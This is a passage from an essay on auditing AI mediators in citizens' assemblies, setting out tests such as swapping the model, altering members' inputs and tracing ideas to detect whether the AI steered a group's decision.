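The sponsoring government usually has most control over the question. In Finland, a steering group made up of researchers, two ministries and Motiva, which gives guidance on energy use, set the assembly's task. Motiva also wrote the briefing on energy advice and supplied two of the three experts on that subject. For that session, the AI wrote bland, nearly identical questions that the members could not edit. The assembly later recommended that Motiva should have sufficient resources. The recommendation may be sound, and tough questioning might not have changed it, but the members did not get the chance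 to ask tough questions. This could have happened without any one person intending it.

Organisers choose the model and write the instructions. The Finnish team considered several models and picked ChatGPT for its price, ease of use and data protection. In Kirklees, the researchers also chose the documents the chatbot could use, which gave them the same kind of influence as someone who picks an assembly's expert witnesses.

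Using AI gives its supplier a part in the process, which a human-run assembly does not have. Weinberg argues that public bodies often lack the staff to judge what they are buying, that they routinely waive or barely use their right to audit the software, and that a supplier can change how the software behaves without asking them. In Camden, the suppliers also helped to design the process. According to New Local, a think tank in the partnership, the partners worked together on everything from the user's experience to "what makes a good deliberation question". The Finnish organisers tried to limit ChatGPT to the members' own material but admit that they could not be certain it drew on nothing else. An open model, like the one in Kirklees, at least lets organisers keep the same version throughout and lets outsiders run it again later.

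Members have the least control when they would have to exercise it alone and afterwards, as Habermolt's unused editing page suggests. They had the most control in Kirklees, where the AI was used only on request, and in the later Finnish sessions, where the main task was rewriting the AI's text. Both arrangements made checking the AI part of the meeting, and neither required technical knowledge.

In one respect, an AI could be easier to control than a human chair. A council may brief a chair in private, and the members will never know what it asked for. An AI's instructions are written down, and anyone can read them. Jäske and colleagues printed their AI's instructions at the back of the evaluation, and the organisers of the next assembly could hand them out on the first morning. If the nine residents had found an instruction to get the group to agree by nine o'clock, one of them would surely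 have asked what would happen if they didn't.

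## How to measure whether the AI has replaced the group's judgement

To find out how an AI affected the residents' decision, the organisers need a record of the evening, because the AI's instructions show only what someone asked it to do. The record needs to include what each member said or wrote, every message from the AI, the drafts it discarded, the exact version of the model, and the votes. Software can keep most of this at little cost. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how Stanford's platform stores a transcript of each turn, who was waiting to speak, which quiet members the platform prompted, and what they did next.

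With such a record and a few questions to the members, an auditor could run eight tests, each relevant to one of the six conditions.

| Test | Condition | What to record and compute | Bad reading | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the mediator | Responsiveness | What other models or people draft from the same stored inputs, and how far the outcomes differ | The outcome depends on the drafter | One model's drafts vary by chance |
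| Change or remove members' inputs | Responsiveness | How often the outcome changes when some members' views do | Reversing most members' views changes nothing | Too few views changed to matter |
| Randomise live panels | Responsiveness | Average and spread of decisions under each facilitator | Similar panels decide differently | A facilitator helped members use what they knew |
| Coverage | Faithful representation | How close each member's view is to the nearest part of the text | The text keeps missing the same kind of member | The text states a view in more general words |
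| Provenance | Adoption of outside ideas | Who first raised each point, and what share of the AI's and the members' points survived | The AI's points survive unexamined while members' points vanish | Members adopted a good idea for their own reasons |
| Blind choice | Approval | Share of members who pick the AI's draft over an unlabelled rival | Most prefer a rival that supports another outcome | The rival is better written |
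| Unaided reasons | Understanding | Share who can explain the decision privately, without the AI | Many can cite only the AI | Some members explain themselves badly |
| Amendments and rejections | Control | Share of drafts that members change or refuse | Members accept even drafts with obvious faults | The drafts were good |

### Giving the same opinions to another model

The swap test fits the definition of substitution most closely, because it keeps the members' views fixed and changes only the AI. It suits the Habermas Machine because members write their opinions before they see anything from the machine. An auditor can give those opinions to a different mediator and compare the results. If the organisers kept every candidate statement from the simulated election that Tessler and colleagues describe, they could also check whether the AI drafted a statement in favour of housing and discarded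 it, or never wrote one.

The residents' evening is harder to rerun. By the second hour, they were answering the AI's questions and reacting to its summaries, so their later remarks reflect some of its influence. Only the views they held before it spoke can be given to another model free of that influence. That alone would make it worth having members write a few lines by themselves at the start.

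*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates a legislature with AI lawmakers, but its procedure would also work with stored human opinions. Each lawmaker's position statement stays fixed, and the mediator receives the statements in random order. The mediator writes several candidate texts from the same input, so any differences between them are due to chance.

Repeated runs matter because a single draft from each model can mislead. Suppose the residents' AI drafts a proposal for a park in 11 of 20 runs, and a second model does so in 9 of 20. With one run each, the auditor might get a park from one and housing from the other, and conclude that the models tend to propose different things when they hardly differ. The residents would still have a problem, because what they voted on would have been chosen almost at random.

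Other sources of noise are easy to overlook. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that a model's behaviour can change between versions of the same service, that the formatting of a prompt affects the output, and that repeated runs can differ even with the randomness setting at zero. Using a model to judge the drafts adds more errors, such as favouring whichever text comes first. The study checked two AI-assisted measurements against coding by hand, and one failed. With nine residents and a few dozen drafts, a person can read the drafts instead.

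### How much of the variation comes from the mediator

Suppose an auditor has stored opinions from three panels, each of which had to say how much of a vacant site should become a park. The auditor runs each panel's opinions through three mediators and gets these shares for the park:

| | Mediator A | Mediator B | Mediator C | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 60% | 66% | 54% | 60% |
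| Panel 2 | 40% | 46% | 34% | 40% |
| Panel 3 | 20% | 26% | 14% | 20% |
| Mediator's average | 40% | 46% | 34% | 40% |

To measure the total variation, take each result's distance from the overall average of 40, square it, and add up the nine squares. The total is 2,616. The panels' averages are 20, 0 and 20 points from 40, and each stands for three results, so the panels account for

3 × (20² + 0² + 20²) = 2,400.

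The mediators' averages are 0, 6 and 6 points from 40, so they account for

3 × (0² + 6² + 6²) = 216.

The mediators' share is 216 / 2,616, or about 8 per cent. Almost all of the variation comes from differences between the panels, as one would hope. The choice of mediator also never changes whether a panel gives most of the site to the park. Panel 1 does so under all three mediators, and the other two panels never do.

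In a second set of results, the panels' averages are closer together, at 45, 40 and 35, and the mediators' effects are further apart. Mediator A does not change the averages, B raises each by 15 points and C lowers each by 15.

| | Mediator A | Mediator B | Mediator C | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 45% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Panel 2 | 40% | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Panel 3 | 35% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
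| Mediator's average | 40% | 55% | 25% | 40% |

Now the panels account for 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150 and the mediators for 3 × (0² + 15² + 15²) = 1,350, or 90 per cent of the combined 1,500. Two panels would give most of the site to the park under B, but none would under A or C.

This share is the same kind of figure as the R² from the public meetings in São Tomé. The stored version is cleaner because every mediator works from the same panels' opinions, so none can look influential just because it got unusual panels.

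### When the share gives the wrong answer

The share compares the mediators' influence with the differences between panels, so it becomes large whenever the panels already agree. If the panels averaged 41, 40 and 39, and the mediators shifted them by 0, +2 and −2 points, the mediators would account for 24 of 30 units, or 80 per cent, even though hardly anyone would care about two points of parkland. The share can also be small when the choice of mediator changes a panel's decision, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the panels averaged 90, 50 and 10 and the shifts were 0, +6 and −6, the mediators' share would be only about 2 per cent, but the middle panel would give the park 56 per cent of the site under one mediator and 44 under another. An auditor should therefore report the shift in points and the number of panels whose decision changes, as well as the share.

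Averages can hide large shifts. In the second table, the three mediators together average 40, the same as A alone, because B and C shift the result by 15 points in opposite directions. A study that pooled them as "AI mediators" and compared them with human chairs who also averaged 40 would find no effect. Shifts can also cancel within a single mediator. Suppose a mediator D gave the three panels in the first table 75, 40 and 5 per cent. Its average would still be 40, although it had moved one panel up by 15 points and another down by 15. The auditor can avoid this by averaging the sizes of the panels' shifts, ignoring their direction. For D this gives (15 + 0 + 15) / 3 = 10 points, which the auditor can compare with the typical difference between two runs of the same mediator.

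A swap test cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Suppose the three mediators in the first table had learned from similar text and each added 20 points to the park. All nine results would rise by 20 and the overall average would rise to 60. Each result would stay the same distance from the average, so the mediators' share would still be 8 per cent. But Panel 2's results would be 60, 66 and 54 per cent, so the park would get most of the site whichever model the town bought. To detect the bias, the auditor needs drafts by several people or figures that the members themselves wrote down privately.

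*Technohybridism* (2026), which discusses how to identify changes that AI has caused, points out that even a comparison with people will show no effect where a machine reproduces patterns that already existed. The comparison will therefore not detect the influence of an AI that favours parks as much as the town's last chair did.

### Changing what the members said

An auditor can also keep the same mediator and change the opinions it receives. If the auditor leaves out the night worker's opinion, the parking strip should probably disappear from the draft. Zaghouani's design for challenging clauses includes a small version of this test. The score is the share of reruns in which the outcome changes, minus the share in which it changes when the auditor alters nothing.

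Removing one person at a time often leaves the draft unchanged, as it should. If seven of nine members want a park, the draft should favour a park whichever member is removed. The more useful test reverses enough opinions to create a new majority. If seven of the nine now want housing and the mediator's draft still favours a park, the mediator is not working from their views. The auditor can keep the altered opinions realistic by borrowing real ones from another panel.

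This test can't replace the swap. All three mediators in the second table give Panel 1 ten points more than Panel 3, so they respond equally well to the panels' opinions. Yet B and C are 30 points apart on every panel.

### Randomising live panels

Stored opinions can't show how the discussion would have gone with another model's draft, since members might have rejected it or talked one another out of it. To find that out, organisers have to assign facilitators to live panels at random.

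Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* describes a real mini-public in Finland whose organisers randomly assigned participants to online discussion with automated moderation, online discussion with a human moderator, or a face-to-face meeting with a human moderator. Opinion moved towards a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing in all three formats. Gelauff and colleagues report that a trial in Nepal with a somewhat different set-up had mostly the same results.

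These results suggest that software can run a discussion without moving opinion in a new direction, but the Stanford platform does very little. It is designed to give no opinions, write no summaries and correct no false statements. It manages the queue, displays arguments that the organisers have vetted, and privately prompts quiet members, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. Participants don't have to agree on anything. An AI that also sums up and drafts has many more opportunities to steer the group, so we can infer little about the residents' AI from the Finnish result.

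The number of panels needed is a serious obstacle. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people, enough for about 265 groups of three, to detect a small change in agreement. They did not size the study to detect steering. No town holds that many assemblies, but organisers could randomise the tables within one assembly if they measured opinions before the tables reported to one another, or several towns could pool their results.

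A difference between facilitators may also be an improvement, as it was in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. When there is no correct answer, the auditor has to look at how the shift happened, for example whether a quiet member shared what they knew or the AI kept repeating one proposal.

### Whose views reached the text

Coverage tests compare what members said with what the AI wrote. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried one on Canada's national AI strategy consultation, which was open rather than an assembly. Officials had used language models, with human review, to process the responses. Mahajan compared the official six-sentence summaries on education and trust with roughly 2,500 to 2,800 responses each.

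The method relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Person *i*'s coverage is

*c*(*i*) = the highest similarity between *i*'s response and any one sentence of the summary,

with a maximum of 1. As a baseline, Mahajan repeatedly drew six responses at random and treated them as a summary. The official summaries did worse than these random ones. Average coverage was 0.514 against 0.565 on education, and 0.533 against 0.579 on trust. Some of the gap may come from style, since one person's answer to a consultation tends to read more like another person's answer than like a sentence of official prose.

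Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average, and finds that the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of respondents on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. But about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line, so an excellent summary and a terrible one would have about the same exclusion rate. When Mahajan moved the cut-off, the rate for education ranged from 1.6 to 31.8 per cent. With other embedding models, 9 to 14 per cent of people switched between included and excluded, which is a lot when only about 16 per cent count as excluded.

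Looking at who falls below the line is more informative. Software had sorted the responses into clusters. In a cluster expressing distrust of technology and oversight, 88 per cent of people fell below the line, compared with none in a cluster about building public trust in AI. Mahajan concludes that the summaries left out dissent, but two other clusters don't fit that pattern. Only 0.7 per cent of people sceptical of AI in education fell below the line, whereas half of those in a cluster called "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" did, even though the summary's first sentence was about transparency. Either that label, which an AI wrote from ten responses, describes the cluster poorly, or the score reflects something besides people's positions.

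Mahajan accepts that a low similarity score is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion. A summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into a concern about job displacement scores lower but arguably keeps the point. A high score can also hide an omission, since a bland question about how the electricity exchange works might score as a close match for the Finnish assembly member's question about leaving it.

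For a short list, auditors can use a stricter standard. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, checked the questions that moderators had put to experts in twelve sessions of three real deliberative polls. Their test is a simpler version of the fairness standard from generative social choice, with *n* people and *k* questions. It looks for the largest group whose members all rate some unasked question higher than any of them rates anything on the list. If that group has *c* members, the score is

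*c* / (*n*/*k*),

and a score above 1 is a failure. The researchers inferred people's ratings from how similar each question was to the one they had proposed themselves.

The human moderators' lists failed in six of the twelve sessions. In the worst case, about 60 of 293 people would have preferred the same unasked question, though a group of 27 would have been large enough to deserve a question. GPT-4o's lists, averaged over 100 attempts, failed in three sessions and scored about as well as or better than the moderator's list in eleven. An auditor who checked only the AI's lists would have reported three failures without learning that the moderators' lists failed more often.

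Meeting the basic standard is weaker evidence than it seems. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions may be enough for a list of seven to pass. Whoever compiles the list can then choose the other five freely, and could replace the group's judgement with their own without affecting the score.

### Tracing ideas through transcripts

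Coverage compares the beginning with the end. A transcript can also show what happened to an idea in between. Poole-Dayan and colleagues traced ideas through a three-day assembly that they held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where nineteen undergraduates made recommendations on campus sustainability with the help of human moderators:

1. Everyone wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio and a transcript of 6,300 turns.
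2. A language model picked out every suggestion, 488 in all.
3. The researchers used embeddings to find the 100 suggestions least like any of the final recommendations.
4. They sorted these by hand to see which ones the assembly had overlooked.

Of the 100 suggestions, 54 were concrete proposals. The researchers judged that 13 of these were practical, distinct from the recommendations, and missed during drafting. Most of the other suggestions overlapped with recommendations or expressed values and priorities. A big gap between what people say and what they recommend is therefore normal. An auditor who treated every lost suggestion as a sign that the AI had replaced the group's judgement would raise many false alarms.

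The method has its own errors. Under its first instructions, the model treated questions and statements of fact as suggestions. Later versions cut these mistakes by 90 per cent, according to another model's estimate, which the researchers spot-checked. The researchers examined only the 100 suggestions most distant from the recommendations, so they could have missed an idea that shared a recommendation's subject but called for the opposite.

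They also could not find out why the 13 ideas disappeared. The reason matters more for authorship than the number. An omission was the students' own if they forgot the idea or lost interest in it, but it might have been an AI's if one had been summarising and had left the idea out of every summary. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to see who last mentioned the idea and whether the next summary included it.

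The record should let people trace a summary back to what participants said, and check which of participants' words reached the summary. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) proposes linking every AI-written theme or summary to the participants' quotes behind it. With such links, the residents could have clicked on "convenience" and found a man explaining his shifts. Mahajan found that about four-fifths of the key phrases in the Canadian summaries came from respondents, but that fewer than a fifth of respondents' phrases reached the summaries. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression, but no six-sentence summary could include most of the more than 2,000 distinct phrases respondents used on each topic.

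An auditor could score the points that survive by comparing the AI's share of first mentions with its share of the conversation, much as the researchers did in the tangram game. The score will miss cases where a member adopts the AI's idea and puts it in her own words. *Technohybridism* calls this appropriation and notes that software for detecting AI-written text can't find it.

### Asking the members

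Some of the best evidence comes from a blind choice, in which members compare the AI's draft with a rival without knowing who wrote either. The Habermas Machine's developers compared its statements with those of amateur human mediators in this way, but they wanted to know which statement people liked better. To detect substitution, the rival has to support a different outcome. The nine residents would see two equally well-written statements in random order, one for the park and one for housing. If six of them picked housing, that would be reason to doubt that the group's unanimous vote for the park reflected its own judgement.

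The nine residents are the whole group, not a sample, and six of them would rather have housing. Their six-to-three split would be weak evidence about the AI's drafting in general, since tossing nine coins gives a split at least that uneven about half the time.

In the test of unaided reasons, an interviewer sees each member alone a day or two later, without the AI or the text. The interviewer asks why the group chose the park, what the best objection was, and what would change the member's mind. Judges who don't know which panels had an AI then score the answers. Panels with human chairs should go through the same interviews, because many people on ordinary committees would struggle with them too.

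People can also make up good reasons afterwards, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, so it helps to check their answers against the transcript. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did something similar by collecting everything each student had said about a recommendation. One student voted on the second day for MIT to sell its endowment's fossil fuel investments, then switched to neutral on the last day. Six others also withdrew their support, and the recommendation failed. The researchers attribute the student's switch to a new insight from an expert, that fossil fuels were a tiny part of the endowment. Yet the student had already made that point on the second day and still supported selling, as a way to raise awareness. After a conversation with the expert, the student gave the same fact more weight. The transcript shows when this happened, but an interviewer could also ask whether the student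 had weighed the expert's reasons or deferred to the expert, which the transcript doesn't show.

Amendments and rejections are easy to count but hard to interpret. Members may leave a draft alone because it is good, because they trust the AI too much, or because they want the meeting to end. Drafts that members write themselves provide a rough baseline. At MIT, the students passed only 16 of their own 29 drafts, with a threshold of 80 per cent. If a similar group approved nearly everything an AI wrote, it would be worth finding out why. Organisers could also tell members in advance that one draft will contain a planted error, such as a claim that nobody made, and see whether they catch it. The warning will make members more careful than usual, so a group that still misses the error has probably stopped checking.

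### Why satisfaction and agreement can't stand alone

The satisfaction scores that organisers already collect and the levels of agreement that developers like to report don't show who settled the outcome. In the second table, every panel could be unanimous and delighted under all three mediators, and the scores would be identical even though B and C gave the park very different shares of the site. Detecting substitution requires knowing where the members ended up and what led them there, not just how closely they agreed.

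Experiments have produced both kinds of misleading score. In the charity study, participants preferred the AI facilitators that had shifted their donations, while agreement barely changed. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), three models all led people to consensus on the United Nations' development goals. ChatGPT's proposals stayed close to participants' initial views, while those from Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba moved further away, a difference that checking only for consensus would have missed.

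The problem gets worse when developers use agreement as the target. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations. One of its main scores is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. A mediator that talks everyone into its own proposal scores as well as one that helps them find the option they prefer. The measurement is also imperfect, since it relies on software to extract attitudes from the conversations, and human annotators judged 11 per cent of these extractions to be wrong.

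Satisfaction and agreement are still worth recording, because a group that is miserable or deadlocked has a problem even if its AI passes every other test.

### What researchers have tried, and who should set the limit

Only some of these tests have been used with real mini-publics. The Finnish trial randomised facilitators, De and colleagues audited the coverage of questions in deliberative polls, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues traced ideas through a small assembly of students. None of the three involved an AI that drafted the group's decision. Mahajan's coverage scores come from a public consultation, and the blind comparisons of drafts come from experiments. Nobody appears to have published a swap or removal test on the stored inputs of a real assembly, so for now those two tests are proposals. Privacy may be part of the reason. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could not release their full transcripts,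 and an auditor would need members' consent to send their words to several other companies' models.

No test has an established threshold for when the AI has replaced the group's judgement. De and colleagues' cut-off of 1 follows from a definition of fair shares, but there is no similar basis for deciding how many points of steering are too many. Statistics can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but how much of a decision a group may lose to its facilitator is a question of values.

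The obvious way to set a limit on the AI's influence is to compare it with a human chair's, but influence that is tolerable from one chair may be too much from a model that shifts thousands of groups in the same direction.

The people bound by the decisions have the best claim to set the limit on the AI's influence. The supplier shouldn't set it, because it wants to pass the tests, and neither should the council alone, because it may like the result. Auditors know what the tests can detect but have no special right to say how much influence the residents should accept. A town could ask a panel chosen by lot, with no AI drafting for it, to set limits for all its assemblies before anyone sees a result. Each assembly could then choose stricter ones. Auditors would explain the likely errors, and the council would have to publish the readings.

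The panel should also decide what happens when a test suggests that the AI has replaced the group's judgement. Because these tests can raise many false alarms, it would be better to send the decision back to the members, with the rival draft beside the original, than to cancel it. The nine residents would then spend another half hour on the decision and vote between the park and housing.
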